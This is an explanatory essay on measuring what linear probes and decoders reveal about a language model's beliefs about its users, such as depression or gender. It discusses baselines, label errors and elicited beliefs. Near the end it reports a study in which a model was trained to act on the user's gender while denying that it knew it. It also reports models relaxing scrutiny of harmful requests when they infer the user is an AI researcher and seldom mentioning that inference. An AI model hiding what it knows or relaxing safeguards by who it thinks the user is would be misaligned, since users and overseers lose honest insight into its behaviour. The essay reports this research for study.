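I(label; activations) = H(label) − H(label | activations)

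H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activations, and H(label | activations) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty can't be measured directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new examples is always at least as large. If half of all users are labeled depressed, H(label) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.6 bits then shows that the activations contain at least 0.4 bits of information about the label, and a probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that they contain at least 0.5. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complicated that probe is.

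Their second argument is more damaging to probing in general. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If no two texts produce identical activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the text from the activations, so no information about the label is lost either. A perfect probe for depression would therefore measure how much people's writing reveals about depression, and it would give the same result for every model that meets this condition.

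Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they recommend studying that instead. This is closer to what most people want from a linear probe. With 200 interviews, no probe comes close to extracting everything in the text, so what is easy to extract matters a lot. Pimentel and colleagues also compared activations from BERT, a widely used language model, with a simpler representation that ignores context, which in theory can't contain more information. Yet their estimate of the information about part-of-speech tags was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) uses the difference between the two probes' errors to show that such comparisons are accurate when the probes fit their data about equally well.

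They also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words. This is a reasonable point about words, because a probe that has memorised "sertraline" as the name of an antidepressant can use it to classify users who weren't in its training data. Memorising that a particular user is depressed doesn't help with other users, so the objection is much weaker against the user-level control.

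### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure that accounts for how hard a probe's accuracy is to achieve. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations are closely related to the labels, a probe can predict most of the labels and Alice needs to send very little.

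The *online code* is the easier version to apply. Alice sends the labels in blocks, with the first block uncompressed. Before each later block, both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the block. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that learns well from few examples therefore produces a short code.

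Take 200 interviews, half of them labelled "depressed". The uncompressed labels cost 200 bits.

| Interviews in the block | Interviews used for training | Average cost per label | Cost of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1.0 bit | 25 bits |
| 25 | 25 | 0.9 bits | 22.5 bits |
| 50 | 50 | 0.8 bits | 40 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 bits | 60 bits |

The total in this invented example is 147.5 bits, a reduction of about a quarter. Coin-flip labels would take at least 200 bits on average, and more if the probe made confident predictions. A second version, the *variational code*, also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a complicated probe makes the code longer.

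Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy on this layer gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length always gave the right one.

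Memorising can still reduce code length. The 267 kilobits for the random tags are about a nineteenth of their uncompressed length, because once the probe has learned the tag for "dog" it can predict the tag for every later "dog". If the same users appear in several blocks, a probe for depression will save bits in the same way, by recognising those users. The blocks therefore need to contain different users, just as training and test sets do.

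### Mistakes that the rater makes consistently

None of these measures shows whether the labels are correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the rater misses everyone who hides their distress, so the probe that detects explicit statements matches every label, while the probe that detects distress matches only 88% of them.

Suppose the researcher splits the data by user and, as a control, shuffles the labels among users. Since 18% of users are labelled "distressed", either probe, retrained on shuffled labels, can do no better on new users than to output "not distressed" for everyone, which is 82% accurate. Subtracting 82 points from each probe's original accuracy gives a selectivity of 18 points for the probe that detects statements and only 6 for the probe that detects distress, so the worse probe keeps its 12-point lead. Its high selectivity correctly reflects that it hasn't memorised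 individual users.

Controls that hold a variable fixed can expose a systematic label error if the error follows a variable that the researcher has recorded. For example, if one interviewer diagnoses depression more readily than the others, shuffling the labels within each interviewer's group will show how much a probe could gain by learning that difference. This control would not expose a tendency that all the interviewers share.

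Mistaken labels can have a shorter description length than correct ones. If raters label everyone who mentions poor sleep as depressed, a probe can learn the rule from a few dozen examples, after which the remaining labels take almost no additional bits to send. Correct labels based on careful interviews would take more bits, because some depressed people sleep well and many people who sleep badly are not depressed.

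## How much of a probe's accuracy does the wording of the text already give?

If raters label everyone who mentions poor sleep as depressed, a classifier that only counts words can learn the rule as easily as a probe can. Training a simple classifier on the same texts and labels, without activations, shows how much accuracy the wording alone gives. If its accuracy matches the probe's, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode anything about the user beyond the wording. Shuffling the labels doesn't detect this problem, because it measures memorisation.

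### The text limits what activations can reveal

Pimentel and colleagues' limit on what activations can contain is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can lose information about its source but can't add any. For a user state, with I standing for mutual information as before:

I(state; activations) ≤ I(state; text)

"Text" here covers everything the model receives, including a system prompt or notes saved from earlier chats. The model also draws on general knowledge about people from its training. It may have learned, for example, that people who cancel plans with friends are sometimes depressed. But anything specific that the activations reveal about the cheerful woman came from her messages.

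A probe that beats a word-count classifier has found information that was already in the text but was harder to learn from word counts. *Conditional probing* gives the example of an encrypted document. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't account for the difficulty of decoding, but a linear classifier could use only the readable version. The paper therefore measures usable information, which is the information a chosen family of classifiers can extract and which computation can increase.

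### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two reference points. The text-only floor is the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees word and character counts and no activations. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

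normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.85 and the ceiling is 0.90. With a floor of 0.60, the normalised score is 0.83, but with a floor of 0.84 it is only 0.17. A probe can score below the floor, but it has to score above it to provide evidence of anything beyond the wording.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build such a classifier. Each text becomes a list of numbers showing how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in it. A weighting called TF-IDF reduces the numbers for words that most texts contain and raises them for rare ones. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, as a probe learns one weight per activation. The researchers also tried classifiers based on word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length, and used the best of all these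 classifiers as their baseline.

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is fair only if both learn from the same examples. If the text classifier is trained on too few, the probe looks better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic comments had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

Floors differ considerably between labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports probes for ten emotions in written descriptions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports probes for the kind of thinking a question requires, on a six-level scale. The table adds the sentiment result from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, which transfers a probe from one model to another. The last column assumes a ceiling of 1.

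| Label | Measure | Guessing | Text-only floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Kind of thinking | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | AUC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

A language model can improve on word counts for sentiment because sentiment often depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". Emotion is the closest of the three to a user state, and the probe adds least there. The probe is more than six times as accurate as guessing but only nine points better than counting words. If people disagree about the emotion in some descriptions, though, the highest achievable accuracy is below 1, and the probe closes more of the gap between word counting and that maximum than the table suggests.

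### TalkTuner's probes against word counts

Garg applied this test to the role-played conversations used to train TalkTuner's probes. The floor classifier's features were single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
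| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor, though by only one point for gender and socioeconomic status. If anything, the comparison favours the probes, because each published accuracy is the highest that any layer reached on the validation data. Garg relies on this raw comparison because normalised scores are not useful here. With headroom of only 0.02 to 0.08, a difference of a few points can move them anywhere between 0.27 and −1.17.

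A classifier trained only on word counts also matched the age labels more often than GPT-4 did, which helps explain why the reading probe did. A few thousand examples of how role-playing models write are therefore enough to beat GPT-4 at this task.

The simulated user's writing contains the cues, since the user's turns alone give floors of 0.91 to 0.98. This follows from how Chen, Wu and colleagues generated the data for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their prompt for a male user included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

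GPT-3.5 wrote some of the conversations and Llama-2-Chat wrote others. When Garg trained the floor classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the model that played the user.

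The source of the training data seems to matter for two of the attributes. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, and changing the source of its training data lowered those scores by five and seven points. For gender, it scored 0.77 before the change and 0.76 after. Llama-2-Chat's male and female users are harder to tell apart by their wording. If probes tested on the same split scored well above the classifier's range of 0.76 to 0.90 after the change, they would have learned something that word counts don't supply.

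Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, since it could infer a user's age and rely on it even if the wording also reveals it. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out, and that a proper test needs conversations whose wording doesn't cue the attribute. But the text must still depend on the attribute in some way, or the activations couldn't depend on it either. The test therefore needs texts from which someone who knows a lot about people could infer the attribute, but a classifier trained on only a few thousand examples could not.

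### Accuracy that rises with depth

Chen and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. They took this to suggest that the probe was "not simply picking up information from the raw conversation text". If the raw words were enough, one might expect a probe on the first layers to do just as well.

A probe on the first layers doesn't have access to the raw words of the conversation, because the reading probes use the last token of the sentence added after it. Before the first layer, that token's vector is identical for every conversation, so a probe on it could do no better than chance. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, layer by layer. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if attention brought in only traces of words such as "homework" and "grandchildren".

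The most important comparison is between a probe's final accuracy and that of a classifier that sees all the words at once. The probes for kinds of thinking also improved with depth. They started above chance, which the researchers attribute to wording, and finished 17 points above the classifier. TalkTuner's reading probes finished level with the classifier.

### Tests that a probe can pass

Garg's best example of probes that beat a wording-only baseline is the set that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for whether a statement is true. Within some datasets, though, wording alone predicts truth well. For statements that one number is larger than another, a classifier that uses only word counts is 99% accurate, because statements that begin with a big number are usually true.

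Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The wording of the number comparisons doesn't help with the Spanish statements, and the floor classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The probes scored 0.97, which is 94% of the headroom between the floor and a ceiling of 1. The models had learned Spanish in training, and the probes could read a signal common to true statements about numbers and vocabulary.

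When the probes and the floor classifier were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the floor classifier got every answer wrong, because a big number at the start now meant the statement was false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. Training on both kinds of comparison removes the shortcut, because a big number at the start then doesn't predict whether the statement is true.

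*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes on 220 requests whose wording is deliberately misleading. The probes predict which capabilities a request calls for, along three dimensions. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat predictions from word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the dimension.

Holmov and colleagues used explicit statements and stereotypical cues to train probes of a language model's beliefs about its user. The probes were almost perfect on similar examples but failed on beliefs that the model had formed in natural conversation.

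A fairer test for a user attribute would train on one type of cue and test on another. Yan and colleagues' matched conversations would suit this test because their cues fall into types such as food, hobbies and cultural references, and no conversation names the user's group. A classifier that has learned which foods go with a group has no weights for hobbies, while a model that infers the group from either type of cue should produce similar activations for both. For depression, an equivalent test would train on users who write about sleep and test on users who write about money or friends, with both depressed and well users in each set.

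### Adding activations to the words

Subtracting the floor from the probe's accuracy can understate how much the probe adds to the wording. Suppose word counts classify 80 of 100 users correctly and a probe on the activations classifies 78 correctly. If the probe is right about some of the users whom the word counts get wrong, a classifier that uses both might be right about 90.

*Conditional probing* measures this gain directly by comparing two probes. One receives both the baseline features and the activations, and the other receives the baseline features with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores is what the activations add to the baseline, which is 10 points here instead of −2. Because both probes receive the baseline features, the activations are no longer penalized for failing to preserve every word.

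The paper's baseline was the model's first-layer word vectors, which ignore context, rather than word counts. Information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. After conditioning on the word vectors, the paper found that only the information those vectors already supplied had faded, while the information that depends on context persisted. This is another reason to draw only weak conclusions from how accuracy changes across layers.

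Garg compared the two measures on Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but not which discs had since been flipped. The activations added nothing to a linear probe's accuracy (−0.001) when the labels were whether each square was black, white or empty, but they added 0.18 when the labels were whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. Activations can therefore seem to add nothing or a lot, depending on whether the probe's labels match how the model organises the information. They could likewise seem to add little to a depression probe if the chatbot represents, say, "needs gentle handling" instead of a clinical category.

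A conditional gain needs to be compared with the largest gain possible on the same data. In one of Garg's simulations, a change in the data cut the gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data revealed less about the answer. The model recovered 95% of the possible gain both times, so the drop was not evidence that its representation had deteriorated. Similarly, a probe may gain less from short chats than from long ones just because short chats contain less information.

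### Changing one feature of a message

A floor shows that wording could explain a probe's accuracy, but not which words the probe responds to. Researchers can identify those words with minimal pairs, changing one feature of a message and measuring how the probe's output changes.

An informal experiment from 2026 tested how small changes in wording affect probe outputs, using 520 pairs built from 48 everyday messages. The probes read age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Adding one emoji changed the mood output in 50% of the relevant pairs, the socioeconomic output in 25% and the gender output in 15%, always from male to female. Words such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the socioeconomic output in 27% of pairs. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. Three larger models showed a similar pattern.

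The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of "male", which corresponds to a total of about 2.75 before the sigmoid. "Dad of three" raised the total to 5.5, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0, a probability of 0.5. A reader would take "mum of three" as settling the question, but the probe added it to the other cues, as a word-count classifier would. These are single phrases, though, and the probe may also be badly calibrated for such short messages.

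A probe that responds to an emoji may still detect more than wording. If the model represents emoji users as women, a perfect probe of that representation would respond in the same way. But the experiment weakens the argument that a signal appearing only in deeper layers reflects more than wording, because the effect of an emoji, a very superficial cue, typically reached the final token only around layer 16.

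The mood results matter most for clinical work. The experimenter found that the mood probe only partly separated the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. Such a probe could misread both the cheerful woman who uses exclamation marks and the contented playwright who writes a bleak monologue.

### Floors and ceilings for clinical labels

A rater who reads only the transcript bases the label on the same words that the floor classifier counts, so the floor may be high, though it need not reach the ceiling. In *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021), people sorted tweets into categories such as suicidal ideation and prevention. Two language models predicted these labels better than a word-frequency classifier did, and in most cases about as well as people did. The raters evidently responded to more than individual words,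 although their labels described tweets rather than users.

When simple wording determines the ratings, a low probe score can be a good sign. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, a word-count classifier could match every label, because the rater labels users as distressed only if they say so. The floor is then 100%, which leaves no headroom, and a probe that is right about every user scores 12 points below it. A floor close to 100% is therefore also a reason to question the labels.

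In clinical interviews, the interviewer's words can also predict the label. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) studied interviews by Ellie, an on-screen character with 191 set prompts, controlled by a person in another room. The labels came from a depression questionnaire. A word-based model that saw only Ellie's prompts reached an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.85 for one that saw only the participants' answers. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

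The model could predict depression from Ellie's follow-up questions without using the participant's answers. For example, when participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asked whether they still went to therapy. A second type of model reached an F1 of 0.84 using only the latter half of Ellie's prompts, as high as with the whole interview, and 0.60 using only the first half.

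*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) found a larger effect with clinician labels. The study used Italian interviews with 116 people, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. One model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants' words, and another scored 0.97 and 0.93. These scores may be too high because they come from the data used to choose the models' settings. On a separate test set of Ellie's interviews, one type of model scored lower with her prompts than with the participants' answers (0.53 against 0.68), and the other scored only slightly higher with the prompts (0.62 against 0.59).

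A probe on such interviews needs to be compared with a baseline classifier that uses only the interviewer's words. Taking activations only from the participant's tokens doesn't remove the influence of the interviewer's questions, because attention has already carried information from the questions into those activations. The researcher has to remove the questions before running the model on the transcript.

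With outcome-based labels, the main difficulty is the limit on how accurately text can predict the outcome. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, 2021) describes a shared task in which teams used donated Twitter posts to predict suicide attempts. The organisers' baseline had an AUC of 0.661 for posts from the 30 days before an attempt and 0.764 for the six months before. In *Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts*, Wang, Badal and colleagues (2021) tried seven other models, with best AUCs of 0.694 and 0.76 for the same two periods.

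These results suggest that the posts don't come close to determining the outcome, but a better model might predict it more accurately from the same posts. One of Wang and colleagues' models went from an AUC of 0.264 to 0.694 when they changed how they trained and selected it. The test was also very small, as the published error rates are consistent with groups of 11 and 15 people.

Assuming a ceiling of 1 can make a useful probe look poor. In the earlier example of medical records, with 10% of users depressed, a perfect probe has a measured AUC of 0.76. A probe with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.71, and a word-count classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.66. The probe therefore recovers half of the headroom above the word-count classifier when the ceiling is correctly set at 0.76, but only about 15% when it is assumed to be 1.

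The normalised score is also one half with perfect labels, since 0.90 is midway between 0.80 and 1. Label errors that depend only on the true state shrink every AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, which cancels in the normalised score only if the ceiling is correct. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by training the strongest available model on the full text, but that model may miss something, which would set the ceiling too low and inflate the probe's normalised score. Reporting the score for several plausible ceilings would show how much it depends on the ceiling.

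## Can the model's own beliefs about the user serve as the labels?

Even a clinician's perfect label can contradict what a chatbot believes about its user, as it does for the contented playwright. A researcher who wants to detect that belief needs to use the belief itself as the label, whether or not it is true. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, arguing that a user representation should match the beliefs that a model reveals in its later behaviour, not the facts about the user.

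Using the model's beliefs as labels keeps the clinician's mistakes out of them, but researchers can't observe those beliefs directly either. They have to infer them from the model's answers and replies, which can also mislead.

### What would make it a belief?

Of Harding's three conditions for a representation, the possibility of error matters most for the choice of labels. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" only for information that is true, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. The chatbot's activations can't carry the information that the playwright is depressed, because he isn't, but the chatbot may still treat him as if he were.

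Allowing for error creates a difficulty that another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. Suppose that one direction in the activations is strong both for users who are depressed and for users who are only writing bleak monologues. If the direction represents "depressed", it is wrong about the writers, but if it represents "depressed or writing bleakly", it is right about both groups. A probe's accuracy can't show which of these it represents, because the activations are the same either way.

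In teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function. In animals, that function comes from evolution and a history of successful use. Language models didn't evolve biologically, but the paper argues that function also depends on how later parts of the system use the state. "Depressed" is then the better reading if later layers use the direction to produce consolation, while the wider reading is better if they use it only to match the tone of a monologue.

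*Representation in large language models* leaves error out of its criteria because, it argues, neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains behaviour by itself. This is an objection to using error as a test for representation, so a representation could still be wrong. The paper also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes the results less general. Under those criteria, a chatbot might represent a user's mood when it offers comfort but not when it recommends films.

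Herrmann and Levinstein propose standards for beliefs in particular. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they list accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use:

- Accuracy means being right about things the model is in a position to know, such as the diagnosis of a user who has just mentioned it.
- Coherence means, for example, that the probabilities of "depressed" and "not depressed" add up to 1.
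- Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, so a direction found in chats about work should also work in chats about recipes.
- Use means that the model's behaviour depends on the representation.

Many structures in the activations could be roughly coherent, so coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief, and neither is accuracy alone. On this account, the facts about a user are a fair test of the model's beliefs only when the model has good evidence of those facts.

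### Putting multiple-choice questions to the model

In 2026, Holmov and colleagues introduced Belief Self-Distillation, a method that gets its labels by asking the model. They defend this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an account of beliefs in terms of their role in explaining and predicting behaviour.

The method covers 13 attributes with 44 possible values in total. Five attributes are social or demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight include the user's intent, trust in AI and perceived emotional state. Perceived emotional state is the closest to a clinical label, and its possible values are neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

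For each conversation, the researchers ask the model several versions of a multiple-choice question about each attribute. The versions use four question templates and vary the order and wording of the options. For example, "stressed" appears as "overwhelmed" in one version and "under pressure" in another. Emotional state has six versions, and each value appears once under each letter, so a tendency to answer "A" doesn't favour any value. The researchers match the model's probabilities for the letters to the values and average them over the versions, excluding any version for which the model doesn't produce a letter. The result is the elicited belief, b, which might be 70% sad and 30% neutral.

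They then run two frozen copies of the model. The teacher receives the conversation and no question, and the researchers take its activation vector h at the last token of the conversation. A matrix A compresses the 4,096 numbers in h to 128:

user vector = A·h

The student receives a question and no conversation. A second matrix, B, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers add to the student's activations:

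student's new activations = student's activations + B·(user vector)

The student now gives its own probabilities, b̂, for the answers. Training adjusts only A and B, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the elicited belief and the student's answer:

loss = Σ b log(b / b̂), summed over the possible values

If the elicited belief is 70% sad and 30% neutral, a student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0. One that gives 50% to each has a loss of about 0.08, and one that gives 10% to sad and 90% to neutral has a loss of about 1.03. The student isn't given the conversation, so all its information about this user comes from the 128 numbers.

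Holmov and colleagues train on the text of about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They discard all annotations, so the training uses no human judgements about users.

The method takes the vector h from before the question, so it avoids the problem with TalkTuner's added sentence. But like TalkTuner's control probes, it may pick up cues that the model combines into a belief only when asked.

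### What the probes could read

To test the method, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the most likely value in each elicited belief. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of an attribute's values, giving rare values the same weight as common ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.70 on the full activations, 0.67 on the 128-number user vectors, and 0.32 on random vectors. The results for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were similar. Compression therefore made the beliefs slightly harder to read, but it helped with steering, since changing the user vector altered the models' answers more often than changing the full activations did.

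Accuracy is a poor measure here because some beliefs hardly vary. Llama's elicited belief about education was "university" in 94% of conversations, and OLMo's belief about emotional state was "neutral" in 82%. Averaging the user vectors over all conversations gives a kind of default user, which the probes on all three models classify as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. A label of "neutral" may therefore reflect the model's default when it has no evidence, and a probe for it may detect only that the user said nothing about their mood.

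Elicited beliefs have one advantage over clinical labels, which is that the full text determines them completely. The model computes them from the conversation and a fixed set of questions, so the ceiling is 1. The text-only floor is unknown unless someone measures it. A word-count classifier trained on the same elicited beliefs would be a harder baseline than random vectors, which are easy to beat.

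Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on explicit cues, as earlier studies did. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request and used the stated attribute as the label. The table gives the macro-F1 of probes on the full activations. Guessing would score about 0.34.

| Model | Training data | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
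| Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Elicited beliefs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | Explicit cues | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Elicited beliefs | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Explicit cues | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Elicited beliefs | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each kind of probe has an advantage in one column. The second kind learned to predict elicited beliefs, which are also the labels for the natural conversations. The first kind has the advantage on the explicit cues, because the dataset has only four phrasings for each value and the researchers split it by request. The same phrasings therefore appear in training and testing, and a probe can score 0.99 by recognising them.

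A fairer comparison uses each probe's score on the data it was not trained for. On Llama, the probes trained on explicit cues score 0.43, and those trained on elicited beliefs score 0.72. The belief-trained probes also transfer better on the other two models. But the training texts differ as well as the labels. The explicit-cue texts are 100 requests with statements added, while the belief texts are about 50,000 varied conversations, so the variety of the text could explain much of the gap. Isolating the effect of the labels requires training on the same conversations twice, once with facts about the users as labels and once with the model's beliefs.

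### Beliefs revealed in replies

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce made this comparison for gender. They infer the model's belief from its replies to follow-up requests rather than asking for it directly. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the reply reveals that the model believes the user lives in Japan. GPT-4.1-mini judges which value of the attribute each reply implies, and the researchers average these judgements to get the *revealed belief*.

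They read these beliefs with a decoder, a second copy of the language model trained to answer questions about the first copy's activations. The technique comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). A researcher can ask the decoder in plain English what the model thinks the user's nationality is, even if the decoder's training data did not cover nationality.

Each training example pairs a system prompt that reveals one of 80 user attributes with a user prompt for which that attribute matters. For example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times each month, and the user asks how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the attribute and the model gave that value more probability than without the system prompt. The second condition removes default assumptions, such as that everyone lives in the United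 States. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed. In the other 80%, the model didn't clearly act on what the system prompt revealed, so the stated attribute would have been a doubtful label for the model's belief.

A more realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with users who had reported their gender. The decoder agreed with the reported gender 61% of the time, while Llama's answers when asked directly agreed 56% of the time. The decoder agreed with Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. Although it was trained on synthetic prompts, it also predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' reported gender. This is good evidence that facts about users are poor labels for a model's beliefs, but the decoder may also have done better because it is much more powerful than a linear probe and receives activations from more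 tokens.

That power makes a decoder's success hard to interpret, which is also why Hewitt and Liang preferred simple probes. A decoder is a language model, so it may infer the user's attribute from the content of the activations even if the first copy never did. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on Pan and colleagues' more general data, which wasn't designed for user beliefs, and it was close to perfect on a set of stereotypical self-descriptions. It may have read each description from the activations and inferred the obvious attribute itself.

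Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit the information that the decoder gets from the activations. An encoder compares each token's activations with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers trained the system on web text and then on Choi and colleagues' data, leaving out gender and age. With enough web text, it answered questions on those two attributes about as well as a decoder that received the full activations.

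People can also inspect the concepts behind an answer. In one example, a system message mentions the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant active concepts include two that respond to the names Jeff and Luis, though neither name appears in the messages. This suggests that gender information had reached the tokens of the user's question. But the system message had supplied that information, so the example doesn't show that the model can infer gender from how someone writes.

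### The model's answers are outputs too

Like a clinician's rating, a model's multiple-choice answer can be unreliable or invalid. It is unreliable if rewording the question would change it, and invalid if it doesn't reflect what the model's other replies depend on.

Holmov and colleagues measured reliability as the share of layouts that gave the most common answer. Averaged over the 13 attributes, it was between 72% and 78% for the three models, which the researchers consider high. Choosing values at random would give an average of about 58% over the same attributes, and about 69% for an attribute with two values and four layouts. The models' answers are clearly more consistent than random guesses, but many change with the wording. Answers about whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial were the most consistent, at 92% to 95%.

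Averaging over layouts reduces the effect of any one wording, but it doesn't correct a tendency that appears with every wording, such as calling people sad too rarely. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their way of eliciting beliefs may affect which beliefs they find, and that their method can find only beliefs about the attributes they chose.

Revealed beliefs also depend on how the request is worded. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Only two requests worked well for gender in the 8B model, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for an obituary. Choi and colleagues found none that worked for the 70B model or for other attributes. They also discarded conversations in which the two requests gave different genders, so the 73% covers only conversations in which the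 two answers agreed.

A model's output can also depend on information that it doesn't state. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case by training Gemma 2 9B to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. On questions whose answers depended on gender, it did about as well as the original model did when told the gender. When asked directly, it denied having this information, but its activations at that point contained strong signals for words related to women. The researchers chose their published examples for clarity, so these don't show how often the signal appears. This model's advice would give correct labels for its belief about the user, unlike its direct answers.

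The gap also appears in models not trained to hide anything. On PRISM, Llama 3.1 70B gave the user's reported gender 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% of the time with multiple choice, while the decoder was right 47% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, report that recent models can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. Holmov and colleagues cite this work as showing that models rarely mention such an inference.

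A probe may find information about the user that the model doesn't use, so a mismatch between activations and answers doesn't always mean that the model is withholding information. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B could separate four age groups, but that the model did little to acknowledge or act on the user's age. If the model doesn't act on the information, then by Harding's conditions the information doesn't represent the user's age.

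### Testing where the label and the belief differ

A researcher who has both a clinician's label and the model's elicited belief about each user can test which one a probe's output matches. The researcher trains the probe only on users for whom the two agree, then tests it on users for whom they differ. If both are binary, the probe's output for each test user matches exactly one of them. The training data favours neither, so the result depends on which signal in the activations was easier for the probe to learn.

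The test set needs disagreements in both directions. The cheerful woman and the playwright both have the label "not depressed" and an elicited belief of "depressed". If all the test users were like them, a probe that rarely outputs "depressed" would appear to track the clinician's labels rather than the model's beliefs. The test set also needs users whom the clinician rates "depressed" and the model doesn't.

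A word-count classifier trained on the same users helps to interpret the result.

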